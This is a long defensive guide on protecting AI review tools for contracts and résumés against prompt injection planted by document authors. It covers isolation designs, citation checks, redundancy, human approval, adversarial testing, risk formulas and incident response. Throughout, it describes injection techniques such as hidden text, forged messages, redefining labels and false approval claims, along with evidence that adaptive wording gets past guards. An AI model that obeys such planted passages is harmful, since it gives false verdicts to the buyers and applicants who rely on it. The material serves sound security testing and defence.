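The experiment does show that the software builds the prompt as intended, with no text from the 72 hostile résumés escaping the fence. A developer needs to test that. The filter results are also informative because the filters are working code that removed or missed actual passages.

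All the planted passages were instructions. A list of false skills inside the fence would raise the merit score, and Barach accepts that a fence cannot prevent this because "the content is being evaluated as data exactly as intended". Most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés was of this kind.

### Designs that restrict what an agent can do

Another family of defences limits the consequences when the model is fooled. In CaMeL, the best-known example, a trusted model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks that origin against a policy before any tool acts on the value.

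For the contract question, the program might be:

```
text = read(contract)
answer = model("Is there a measurable service commitment?", text)
record(answer)
```

A planted passage cannot add a step to this program, send the contract elsewhere or open another file. But it can still make the second line return a false "yes", which the interpreter then records as the answer.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper lists text-to-text harm, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary, as an explicit non-goal. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the CaMeL paper, uses the example of an agent that emails a schedule to the user's boss. In a CaMeL-style design, a planted calendar entry can change the email's text but not its recipient.

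Tracking where data came from doesn't solve the problem either. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, shows that untrusted data cannot influence a value labelled as trusted. A verdict on a supplier's contract always depends on the supplier's text, so it can never be labelled as trusted. A policy that accepted only trusted values would block every verdict, correct or not.

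A program may also branch on the answer, for instance by sending a contract to signature after a "yes" and to a lawyer after a "no". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the resulting weakness "branch steering", because untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs. In this example, a supplier needs only a "yes" for the contract to go to signature without a lawyer's review.

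CaMeL completed only 13.3% of the tasks in the Amazon tests when nobody attacked, so its 1.3% there is a weak counterexample. Its policies required values such as a refund amount to come from trusted fields, which probably blocked much of the legitimate work too. On AgentDojo, a different set of tasks, CaMeL completed 77% under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A buyer whose review tool can also send email or edit records has good reason to use such a design, but needs other measures to protect the verdict.

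### One call for each document

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss résumé screening as one of ten case studies. They reject the simplest design, in which a model reads all the résumés together, because one applicant's text can then affect everyone's result. They describe three alternatives:

- Software compares each résumé with the job requirements and returns the most similar ones, without a language model reading the résumés.
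- A separate model call reads each résumé and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, or returns a score. Ordinary code then does the ranking.
- A trusted model writes a template for the summary without seeing any résumé, and quarantined models supply the values that go into it.

With any of these designs, an applicant can no longer order the model to ignore her rivals. Fixed fields also prevent one stage from passing an order to the next, because a field that accepts only a number of years cannot hold a sentence. But an applicant can still raise her own rank, and in the third design she can still make a quarantined model report experience she doesn't have. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the tool point to the source of each value so that the recruiter can check it.

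They consider this remaining risk modest, partly because an applicant could get the same result with a particularly good-looking résumé. They reason similarly about a tool that looks for invoices, since anyone who can trick it into accepting a file could have sent a real invoice instead.

This reasoning doesn't apply to contracts, because a supplier that honestly promises 99.9% availability has to provide it, whereas a planted passage gets a "yes" from the review without obliging the supplier to provide that availability.

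Reviewing each résumé in a separate call protects honest applicants from instructions in their rivals' résumés. But the short phrases that inflate a model judge's scores work less well when the judge compares texts, so the employer gives up whatever protection comparison provides.

### Separate chunks and the rule that combines them

Within a single contract, isolation means that each chunk gets its own model call, which includes no other chunk's text or answer. How much this helps depends on which answer the supplier wants.

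| Question | Supplier wants | Combination rule | What one planted passage can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier raise prices without limit? | No | Any yes raises a flag | Suppress the flag on its own chunk |
| Is there a measurable service commitment? | Yes | Any yes is enough | Produce the yes from any chunk |

In the price question, the unlimited right is in chunk 9 of 13. If the model reads the whole contract in one call, a passage on any page might lead it to ignore that clause. If the model reads each chunk in a separate call, a passage in chunk 2 can change only the answer for chunk 2, which would have been "no" anyway, and the call for chunk 9 still raises the flag.

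The supplier will therefore put the passage close to the clause. A buyer can respond by cutting the contract at random points. If the passage and the clause are d tokens apart and each chunk has L tokens, the chance that they share a chunk is roughly

1 − d/L

With chunks of 512 tokens, a passage 300 tokens from the clause falls in the same chunk 41% of the time. If the buyer cuts the contract twice at independent random points and accepts a flag from either reading, the passage has to share a chunk with the clause both times to affect both readings, which happens 17% of the time. For a passage 50 tokens away, the figure is 81%. Random cuts therefore give the supplier a reason to place the passage right beside the clause, where a lawyer who follows up any flag would see both.

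For the service-level question, isolation gives the supplier more chances. If a passage produces a false "yes" in its own chunk with probability s, and the supplier plants one in each of m chunks, the chance of at least one false "yes" is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

assuming that the chunks are independent. With s at 20%, a single passage works one time in five, but thirteen of them succeed 94% of the time. Using so many passages makes discovery more likely, but a supplier can make them all look like ordinary contract language.

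Requiring more yeses would not help, because an honest contract may state its uptime guarantee only once and so produce the same one "yes" and twelve noes as the hostile one. Code that receives only the thirteen answers cannot tell the two contracts apart, so it also needs the clause that led to each "yes".

Isolation also causes mistakes when nobody is attacking, because contracts are full of cross-references. Clause 4 may promise 99.9% availability "subject to Schedule C", and Schedule C, eleven chunks later, may state that all targets are estimates. The call that reads clause 4 returns "yes", the call that reads Schedule C returns "no", and the rule produces a wrong "yes".

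The tool can fix this by following references and putting Schedule C into the same call as clause 4. But the supplier writes the references, so it can plant a passage in Schedule C and get it into the review of any clause that mentions the schedule. A reasonable compromise is to have ordinary code follow only explicit references and definitions, and log what it adds. A lawyer should review any contract with references the code can't resolve, including references to documents the supplier didn't send.

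### Checking the answer against the clause it cites

A tool can require each "yes" to come with a quotation of the clause that justifies it. The quotation allows three checks:

1. Ordinary code confirms that the words appear on the rendered page, allowing for stray spaces. Checking them against the extracted text isn't enough, because a hidden sentence would match.
2. A new model call sees only the buyer's question, the quoted clause and anything the clause refers to, and decides whether the clause answers the question.
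3. A person reads the clause.

An order elsewhere in the contract does not directly influence the second check, because that call never sees it. If the first call obeyed the order, it still has to quote something, and neither an order to answer "yes" nor a statement that counsel has approved the service levels is a service commitment. Such checks also cover plain false statements, as Heimann and colleagues suggested.

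The Amazon group's definition of an attack can help a buyer write the second prompt. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues call planted content an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. A supplier has the authority to decide what it promises, but not whether the promise meets the buyer's definition of measurable. The prompt can therefore tell the model to use the clause as evidence of what the supplier promises, and to disregard any statement in it about how a reviewer should classify the clause.

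The checks have several weak points. The quoted clause can contain a hostile sentence, so the second call still reads some text that the supplier chose. With a limit on citations, the tool may quote a genuine paragraph and miss the exclusion that cancels it. Planted data is even harder to guard against, because both calls may treat a table of last year's uptime figures as a commitment.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that citations are useful only if people read them, and that authors who can see which passages a tool cites can write new passages to match. They also note that citations show what a tool selected but little about what it left out.

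Nobody has measured these checks on hostile contracts. The nearest figures are for ARGUS, which lets an agent act only if the user's request or apparently sound evidence supports the action. It reduced attack success from 17.0% to 9.8%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 95.3% to 78.9%. A contract tool would probably face a similar trade-off. It would send more honest contracts to a lawyer because it couldn't find a clause that satisfied the check.

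### Evidence for a clean verdict when the clean answer is no

A buyer can require a supporting quote from the document for the answer "yes, there is a service commitment", but not for "no, there is no unlimited right to raise prices", because a missing clause has no words to quote.

One solution is to ask a question whose answer is a clause. For example, the tool can quote the clause that governs price changes and report its limit, such as 3% a year. If it finds no such clause, or the clause has no number, the contract goes to a lawyer. A passage that causes the model to omit the price clause would therefore send the contract to a lawyer instead of getting it passed as clean. To avoid that, the supplier would have to get the model to quote a limit that appears somewhere in the contract. The supplier could write in a false limit, but that limit might be binding once the contract is signed,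 which makes the attack less attractive.

The same principle covers the templates that ask the model not to answer. The tool should count a blank, a refusal, a timeout or a reply in the wrong format as "not reviewed", never as clean, as the code scanners' silent failures showed. It should also confirm that every chunk got an answer before it reports a "no". These rules are easy to program, and their main drawback is that more contracts go to a lawyer.

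### A second model

A buyer can have two models review the contract and accept a "yes" only if both give it. Suppose that a passage fools each model 20% of the time. If the models fail independently, it fools both 4% of the time. If they always fail on the same contracts, the second model adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. In general, when each model fails at rate s and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is

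s² + ρs(1 − s)

which gives 12% when ρ is 0.5.

Evidence about real pairs of models is thin. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested passages placed in research papers and meant to work on several models. The passages succeeded every time against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 43% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requiring GPT-4o and Claude to agree would have stopped none of them, although different companies make the two models. Requiring Gemini to agree as well would have lowered the success rate to 43%, the same as using Gemini alone. These models are no longer current, but Zhou's team also found that passages refined against one model often worked on another.

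Redundancy can also require much more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) added redundancy checks to agents that operate a computer through its screen. With one check, the system used 6.57 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and two attacks still got through.

Two models are more likely to make different mistakes if they see different material, so giving both the same text and prompt is probably the least useful arrangement, though it is the easiest to build. One model could instead read the whole contract and the other only the quoted clause, so that the citation check also serves as a second opinion. Or one could read page images and the other extracted text, in which case a disagreement might reveal a difference between the images and the text.

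The second model also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. If each model wrongly returns "no" for 5% of the contracts that do contain a commitment, and their errors are independent, at least one model will return "no" for 9.75% of those contracts. When the models disagree, the buyer should send the contract to a lawyer instead of rejecting the supplier.

### A tool that can object but not approve

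Finally, the buyer has to decide what effect the tool's answer has. In the strictest arrangement, the tool can raise a concern but cannot clear a contract. A contract that gets a "no" goes back to the supplier, and a lawyer still reads every contract that gets a "yes" in the ordinary way. The supplier then gains almost nothing from a false "yes" and has little reason to try the attack. This works only if the lawyer reads as carefully as before, because a lawyer who relies on the "yes" to read less carefully is letting the tool clear contracts.

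This arrangement gives up much of what the buyer paid for. Suppose the company receives 1,000 contracts a year, a full reading takes an hour, and the tool returns "yes" for 400. The tool saves the 600 hours that the other contracts would have taken, but the lawyers still spend 400 hours reading the contracts marked "yes".

As a middle course, a lawyer can read only the quoted clause and its cross-references for each "yes". The supplier's passage then has to fool a lawyer who is reading the words that are supposed to contain the commitment. At five minutes each, these checks take about 33 hours. If the lawyers also read the 40 most valuable contracts in full, whatever the tool's answer, the total is 73 hours.

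Human approval is less reliable when people have too much to approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can also target the approver's judgement. A purchasing manager who sees four hundred quotations in a row may start approving them without reading them. The buyer should assign approval to someone who knows what a measurable commitment looks like, and show that person the clause before the tool's answer.

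An employer with 10,000 résumés can't adopt the strict version, because it needs the tool to decide which ones go unread. It can still limit the tool to drawing up a shortlist and have a recruiter verify the listed qualifications before inviting anyone to an interview. A hidden list of skills then gets an applicant's résumé read but doesn't get her an interview. The résumé of the honest applicant she displaced still goes unread, and the recruiter never learns about it.

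### Measures against each kind of passage

The table uses the earlier example of a supplier whose contract has no measurable commitment and who wants a "yes". The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested all these measures on one set of contracts. The passage is in plain view in every row except the first two. The table has no column for reviewing the contract in separate chunks, because a single false "yes" is enough for the supplier. It also omits adding a second model, because the value of doing so depends mainly on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

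| Passage | Reading page images | Fence or trained separation | Separate check of the quoted clause | Lawyer reads the quoted clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Removes most of it | Depends on the wording | Stops it if the quotation must appear on the page | Cannot find the words on the page |
| Text layer that differs from visible words | Removes it | No effect | Stops it if the quotation must appear on the page | Sees the real wording |
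| Direct override | No effect | Helps, but fails against adapted wording | Likely to stop it | Stops it |
| Forged earlier message | No effect | Helps, but fails against adapted wording | Likely to stop it | Stops it |
| Imitated delimiters | No effect | Helps if the tool deletes its own markers | Likely to stop it | Stops it |
| Drafting note | No effect | Helps with the order, not the false claim | Likely to stop it | Stops it |
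| Clause addressed to software | No effect | Helps somewhat | Likely to stop it | Stops it |
| Limit on citations | No effect | Helps somewhat | May miss an exclusion elsewhere | May miss an exclusion elsewhere |
| Out-of-scope declaration | No effect | Helps somewhat | Stops it if a blank never counts as clean | Gets the contract as "not reviewed" |
| Claim of approval or side letter | No effect | Little effect | Likely to stop it | Asks for the proof or the letter |
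| Planted data | No effect | No effect | Uncertain | Stops it if she asks what happens when the supplier misses the figure |
| Plain false statement | No effect | No effect | Likely to stop it | Stops it |
| Tuned string | No effect | Uncertain | Helps if the string is outside the quotation | Notices it if it looks like nonsense |
| Favourable framing | No effect | No effect | Helps if the praise is outside the quotation | May be persuaded too |

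## Testing the tool and estimating the remaining risk

A buyer has to test its own tool, from the input file to the final yes or no. It can't infer its own flip rate from experiments on research papers, and nobody has tried all the measures in the last table on one set of contracts. Pasting contract text into a chat window skips the extraction, the division into chunks and the rule that combines the answers, so it won't reveal weaknesses in those parts.

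### Questions that a passage could change

The test needs a question whose true answer varies between contracts. Heimann and colleagues avoided questions such as whether a contract provides for services, because the answer was yes for almost all their contracts. A supplier's passage cannot flip a verdict that is already yes, so the flip rate would be close to zero however weak the tool was.

The choice of contracts can hide flips in the same way. Suppose that 240 of 300 test contracts get a yes before the tester plants a passage, and the passage flips half of the other 60. The flip rate is only 10% overall, but it is 50% among the contracts where a supplier would need the passage. The tester should mostly use contracts whose right answer is no, and report both rates. A smaller group of contracts with a real commitment will show how often the defences delay an honest supplier.

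Testing guards on one question is not enough, because the guards' ranking changed when Heimann's team asked about confidentiality instead of service levels. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, similarly reports that defences that work on one set of tests often fail on others. A buyer should test every question that a lot of money depends on.

The organisation testing the tool should also run the tests with the tool's defences switched off. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for AI agents. Its standard attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so almost any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

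### Four copies of each contract

For each contract, the tester prepares a clean copy, a hostile copy and two controls. One control adds a harmless paragraph, such as an ordinary notice clause, and the other adds a harmless instruction to software, such as a request to mention the effective date. Both additions are about as long as the planted passage and go in the same place. The results below are invented and cover 200 contracts whose clean copies got a "no".

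| Copy | Verdict changed to yes | Guard raised a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy, reviewed again | 2 (1%) | 4 (2%) |
| Harmless paragraph | 5 (2.5%) | 30 (15%) |
| Harmless instruction to software | 6 (3%) | 120 (60%) |
| Planted passage | 36 (18%) | 130 (65%) |

The guard flags 65% of attacks, but it also flags nearly as many of the harmless instructions used as controls. It is therefore mostly reacting to any sentence that addresses software, and a claim that addresses nobody would probably get past it. The controls change the flip rate less. About 15 of the 18 percentage points come from what the passage says, and any similar edit would have produced the rest.

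The tester should run each copy several times, with the settings the buyer uses. Al Masoud and colleagues list consistency between runs among the checks on a model judge. Suppose a passage produces a yes in 20% of runs. It may always work on a fifth of the contracts, or it may work a fifth of the time on every contract, and the tester can't distinguish these cases with one run per contract. The second case is worse if suppliers can resubmit. A supplier that submits its contract ten times, with a trivial edit each time, would have an 89% chance of at least one yes.

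### Counting changed verdicts, by kind of passage

The tester should count an attack as successful when it changes the verdict in the author's favour. Counting how often the model follows an instruction would miss every passage that contains no instruction, such as a false reference to a side letter, and counting the guard's alerts would leave out the passages the guard missed.

Barach compares each hostile résumé with its clean copy and counts an attack as successful if the screener obeyed an order, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict improved to the top class. The comparison is right, but a buyer with a yes-or-no tool needs only the last condition. Blanks and error messages should have their own column, because whether they help the supplier depends on what the buyer's staff do with them.

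Ordinary code can compare two yes-or-no fields. If the tool writes a summary, the tester might use another model to judge whether the summary has changed for the worse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such automatic raters can also be manipulated, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

An average over different kinds of passage can make a tool look safe when one kind defeats it. If nine kinds never work and the tenth works 40% of the time, the average is 4%, but a supplier who knows which kind works will succeed 40% of the time. Averages can hide a guard's weaknesses too. In Heimann's tests of single sentences, PIGuard flagged an average of 18% across five kinds of harmful order. It flagged 60.7% of the orders to leave something out of the output, but only 21.4%, 7.1%, 1.8% and 0.0% of the other four kinds.

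The highest of ten rates is slightly exaggerated, since some of that passage's flips will have been luck. The tester can correct for this by running the passage again on contracts that weren't in the first round.

### Passages from someone who has not seen the defence

A developer who writes both the defence and the test tends to test the defence on passages it was built to stop. Barach, who wrote both, partly allowed for this by rewording half of his passages to evade his own filter. Detection was 100% for the documented wordings and 88.9% for the reworded ones, though someone else might have thought of rewordings that he didn't.

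Heimann and colleagues had the test sentences written by GPT-6 Astra Light, a model from a different developer than the one behind their detector. They gave it a review question, the name of the party concerned and six genuine clauses on the subject, but not their list of attacks, their categories or their detector's definition of manipulation. For each of four new questions, it wrote twelve hostile sentences, each paired with a harmless one of similar length that also addressed an automated reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the sentences without seeing the labels, and its answers matched the labels 91.7% of the time.

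Most guards did about as well on these sentences as on the original passages, but PIGuard and the first version of ProtectAI's guard did much worse. Both had relied heavily on one kind of instruction in the original set, which the new sentences worded differently.

A buyer can copy this method by asking a lawyer from another team to write the passages. The lawyer needs the question, the answer the supplier wants and a few real clauses, but nobody should tell the lawyer how the screening works. The developers must not see the passages until the test is over. Once they have adjusted the tool to stop those passages, reusing them only shows whether the adjustment worked, so the next test needs new ones.

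### An attacker who adapts

All the passages described so far are fixed before the test begins. An adaptive attacker writes a passage, sees how the tool responds, and writes a better one. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

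Ma and colleagues used a much weaker attacker, a model that had six attempts to rewrite each passage and whose only feedback was how often each attempt had worked. The table compares fixed and adaptive passages in both studies. The figures from Ma's study are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tested by | Fixed passages that succeeded | Adaptive passages that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
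| Spotlighting and sandwiching | Nasr and colleagues | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign, which trains the model | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Ma and colleagues | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes suspected instructions | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Ma and colleagues | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Ma and colleagues | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The rate depends on the attacker's effort. PIGuard let through 28.0% in Ma's study but 71% in Nasr's, where the attacker could see the guard's confidence score and had far more computing power. The setups also differed in other ways. A percentage from an adaptive test therefore means little without the number of attempts.

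Keeping a defence secret helps only a little. MELON is a defence that runs an agent a second time with a hidden dummy request and compares what it does in the two runs. Nasr's attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% of the time when the attacker had read the paper and the code. In a red-teaming competition (an organised attempt to break a system), more than 500 people collectively succeeded on every case in a selected group, compared with 69% for the automated search. A single supplier doesn't have 500 people, so the competition measures how breakable the defences are, not how often a supplier would break one.

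Most of these attacks tried to make an agent take an action. The test of DataSentinel came closer to an attack on a verdict, because the attacker had to make a model do a different classification task from the one it was given. The successful passage redefined the labels instead of telling the model to disobey. A passage like this would fit naturally in the definitions section that most contracts have, so a tester should try passages that change what "service commitment" means.

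Two defences in Ma's study, CaMeL and a similar design called ROPE, did resist rewording. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used more than 20,000 adaptive attacks to test nine arrangements for protecting secrets. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Neither result helps a contract buyer much. A filter can search a reply for a known secret, but it can't detect a false yes by searching the reply, because a true yes would look the same.

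### Failed attacks that prove little

An adaptive test can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to attack a new defence with a published optimisation program. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never had a single success to learn from, and the researchers did not count this as robustness. A buyer can guard against being misled in this way by first running the attacker on the undefended tool. If the attacker can't flip verdicts there, its failure against the defended tool is not evidence that the defence works.

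The fixed and adaptive tests should use the same contracts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates in fixed tests had rates of up to 50.0% in adaptive ones. But the fixed tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive tests only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap.

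A defence can also get a perfect score by sending every contract to a lawyer. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for adaptive tests of agents in which the attacker knows the policy the defence enforces. The tester reports successful attacks, how much ordinary work the system still completes, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much overhead the monitoring adds. For a contract tool, the last three correspond to the share of honest contracts that still get the right answer, the share that go to a lawyer, and the added time and expense.

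The buyer could give a tester a copy of the tool, a description of its defences and a hundred attempts at each contract. The tester's report should show for how many contracts the verdict had flipped after one, ten and a hundred attempts. One attempt represents an applicant who guesses, and a hundred represent a supplier with its own licence for the tool.

### What no flips in 60 trials can show

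Suppose that the tester plants a passage in 60 contracts and no verdict changes. If the true flip rate were π and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n trials would be (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this equal to 5% to find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

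(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The answer is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut for more than 30 cases, to remind surgeons that an operation with no complications so far still carries risk.

| Trials with no flips | Exact upper bound (95%) | 3/n |
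|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The true rate is probably lower than the bound. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate, which gives 0.7% after 60 trials and 0.13% after 300.

The number of trials that support a bound is often smaller than the total number of runs. Five runs on each of 60 contracts make 300 runs, but runs on the same contract resemble each other, so the bound stays closer to 5% than to 1%. Sixty contracts written from one supplier's template may provide little more evidence than one. If the tester spreads 300 contracts over ten kinds of passage, each kind gets 30 trials and a bound of about 10%.

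More trials don't solve the problem of an adaptive attacker. The bound applies only if future passages are drawn at random from the same source as the tested ones. Imagine a thousand possible wordings, ten of which always flip the verdict. A tester who tries 60 at random has a 55% chance of finding none of the ten and would then report a flip rate of at most 5%. That bound is correct for a random wording, whose true flip rate is 1%. But a supplier with its own copy of the tool can keep trying wordings until it finds one of the ten, which takes about a hundred attempts, and then send only that one, with a flip rate of 100%.

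An adaptive program chose each of the 15,000 attacks in response to earlier ones, so the absence of leaks doesn't cap the risk at 3/15,000, or 0.02%. Such a bound is meaningful if each trial is a separate attacker. If 20 testers work independently with a hundred submissions each and none succeeds, up to 14% of similar testers might still succeed with the same budget. The result doesn't cover attackers with more skill or more attempts. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test can never prove it robust.

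### From test results to false cleans in a year

The buyer can combine its results in one formula:

expected false cleans = documents × share hostile × flip rate × share missed by screening × share missed by people

The numbers in this table are invented. In the middle column, authors plant orders to the review system in their documents, and the screening usually catches these orders. In the last column, the authors have switched to calmly worded false claims, such as a statement that counsel has approved the terms.

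| Contracts remaining in a year | Orders | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hostile (1%) | 100 | 100 |
| Would get a changed verdict (20%) | 20 | 20 |
| Missed by screening (10% or 80%) | 2 | 16 |
| Missed by people as well (50%) | 1 | 8 |

The buyer's tool, staff and suppliers are the same in both columns, but the risk is eight times as high because the authors changed their wording. A buyer that tested its screening only on orders would expect one false clean a year but would actually get eight.

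An estimate of one false clean a year is also hard to check against experience. If false cleans happen independently, 37% of years will have none even when the estimate is right. In the other years, the buyer may still not notice them, because a false clean stays hidden until the service fails.

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the tester measures each one on the documents that got past the earlier checks. The tester should therefore measure the flip rate on passages that the screening misses, which may be more persuasive than the ones it catches. If false claims flip 40% of verdicts instead of 20%, the last column ends at 16.

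The share that people miss is the hardest to measure, because lawyers read more carefully when they know they are being tested. If the legal department agrees, the buyer can put altered contracts in the ordinary queue, count how many are approved, and withdraw them before anyone signs. Even 30 contracts would give a better estimate than a guess of 50%.

To be safe, a buyer might put the upper bound into the formula wherever a test found nothing. Quigley and colleagues point out that the pessimism compounds when such bounds are multiplied. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can backfire in later decisions, and prefer to use all the available information candidly. Suppose the passage flipped none of 60 verdicts and the screening missed none of 60 passages. With the other numbers as before, the formula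 gives one false clean in eight years if both rates are estimated as 3/n, and one in 450 years if both are estimated as 2/(5n). The difference comes entirely from the choice of estimate, and neither figure allows for an author who adapts. The buyer would learn more from working through a few scenarios with different authors than from refining one number.

### The weakest number in the formula

The 1% in the example comes from the hireEZ résumés because we had no count for contracts. There is little reason to expect the same share among contracts, because the résumé count covers only hidden text and suppliers weigh different gains and penalties than applicants do.

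Even the résumé data supports very different figures. Explicit instructions appeared in about one résumé in 1,400. At that rate, 10,000 contracts would include about seven hostile ones, and the example with orders would give one false clean in 14 years. Among suppliers who expect to fail the review, the share of hostile contracts could just as well be above 1%. The rate of false cleans is proportional to this share, so the buyer should calculate it for a low, a middle and a high value, and search its own archive to narrow the range.

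An average share also doesn't show which contracts are likely to be attacked. An author gains more from a changed verdict on a valuable contract, so hostile passages are likely to be more common in valuable contracts. Suppose a false clean costs the buyer $2,000 on any of 9,500 small contracts and $200,000 on any of 500 large ones. If hostile contracts are spread evenly, the average false clean costs $11,900. If half of the hostile contracts are large, the average is $101,000, although the expected number of false cleans is still one a year.

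This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement. It is weakened by the fact that large suppliers risk more if the buyer finds the passage, and that lawyers usually read large contracts more closely. A buyer can allow for both by applying the formula separately to each range of contract values, with a separate estimate for each range of the share that people miss, and multiplying each result by the loss in that range.

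### What the written threat model should record

Someone who joins the company two years later should be able to see from the written threat model what the buyer assumed and which assumptions it tested. It should record:

- each question the tool answers, and what happens after a yes, a no and a blank
- who writes the documents, what they gain from each verdict, and how much a false clean would cost the buyer
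- which parts of a file the author controls, and which formats the tool accepts
- what the author can learn about the tool. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model itself, attackers who see its scores and attackers who see only its final answer. A supplier is usually in the last group, unless the product displays a confidence score.
- the kinds of passage the defences should stop, and the person or software responsible for the rest, such as visible false statements
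- the versions of the model, the extraction software, the guard and the prompt, with any thresholds
- test results for each kind of passage, with the number of contracts and runs, the denominator, the author of the passages and the number of adaptive attempts
- the risk estimate, with a note beside each factor on whether somebody measured it, borrowed it or guessed
- the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, and the date of the next review

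### When to reopen it

Any change to the model, the extraction software, the guard or the prompt can invalidate earlier test results. Barach's software runs its test set whenever a developer changes the code, and rejects the change unless the defence still removes at least 95% of successful attacks. A buyer can do the same with its fixed passages, and should also run them every month if a vendor hosts the model, because the vendor may update it without notice. Passing this check shows only that known attacks still fail, so a buyer that adopts a new model or screening method also needs another held-out set and another adaptive test.

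Changes in how the buyer uses the verdict are easier to overlook, because the software stays the same. The buyer should revisit the threat model if contracts that get a yes start going straight to signature, if fewer lawyers have to check more quotations, or if the tool is used for a new question or type of document. It should also do so if the vendor starts selling the product to suppliers or showing users a confidence score, since either makes rehearsal easier.

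Outside events matter too, such as a published attack on one of the tool's components or a planted passage in a real contract. A sudden fall in the number of flags is also worth investigating. Suppliers may have stopped trying to fool the tool, but the number would also fall if they had found wording that the guard misses.

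## Responding to a document that seems to address the reviewer

Suppose the buyer's screening software flags a contract because one paragraph contains instructions for automated reviewers on what to record. The paragraph may be an attack or a note somebody forgot to delete. The buyer has to act before it knows which, so its first steps should be defensible in either case.

### Six steps, in order

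1. Preserve the original. The buyer saves the file exactly as it arrived, with the email or upload record. It also keeps the tool's prompt, settings, logs and answer, as Bush and Gray recommend for any suspected injection.
2. Show the passage to a person. She needs the extracted text beside the rendered page, to see what the passage asks for and whether a reader would have noticed it. She should not follow any link in it.
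3. Withhold the automated verdict. The contract's status becomes "not reviewed", whether the tool answered yes or no.
4. Review a copy without the passage.
5. Ask the author where the passage came from.
6. Decide on consequences.

Saving the original file comes first, because a supplier that hears about the problem may send a corrected file and call the old one a draft. The saved file needs careful storage, and so does any incident report that quotes the passage, because the company's own AI tools may read the report later. Storing the quotation as an image reduces that risk.

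Removing one passage may not be enough for step 4. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes a court's finding that a litigant had put the same hidden instruction under the heading and at the end. The buyer should search the whole file and any others from the same author, and run both versions several times. If the verdict doesn't change, the passage probably failed, but it may still have been deliberate.

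A visible passage deleted from the review copy is still in the contract, so a buyer who signs the original agrees to it. The supplier therefore has to send a new version, which the buyer must compare with the old one and review again.

### Blocking a verdict or blocking an author

A false alarm does little harm if the tool only withholds a verdict, because a lawyer then reads the contract. But if the tool rejects the contract, an honest supplier loses the sale. Since most flags on contracts are likely to be wrong, automatic rejection is hard to justify.

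An alert alone is too weak, because a purchasing manager who sees "yes" with a small warning beside it may act on the "yes". Withholding the verdict makes someone check the document. Models rarely mention the passages they resist unless asked. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes giving ChatGPT a court motion with hidden instructions and asking for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it answered that it had noticed and ignored one.

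A withheld verdict needs a deadline. If an employer leaves a flagged résumé unread until it has filled the job, it has rejected the applicant without deciding to. An automatic hold makes more sense for software packages, which can do harm sooner.

### Innocent text that looks like an attack

The person who reads the passage can often settle the matter without asking anyone.

| What the check finds | Possible innocent source | What would help to settle it |
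|---|---|---|
| Invisible text behind a scanned page | Character recognition that makes the scan searchable | The text matches the visible words, apart from recognition errors |
| Text attached to a picture | A description for blind readers | It describes the picture and asks for nothing |
| Stray words in white or tiny type | A template or file converter | Other files from the same program contain the same words |
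| A note that the parties settled a point elsewhere | A drafting note left in by mistake | The lawyers can produce the correspondence |
| An order to notify or record something | Ordinary legal language | The order makes sense when addressed to a person or a party |
| An instruction to AI in borrowed text | A downloaded template or a colleague's draft | Earlier versions show who added it |

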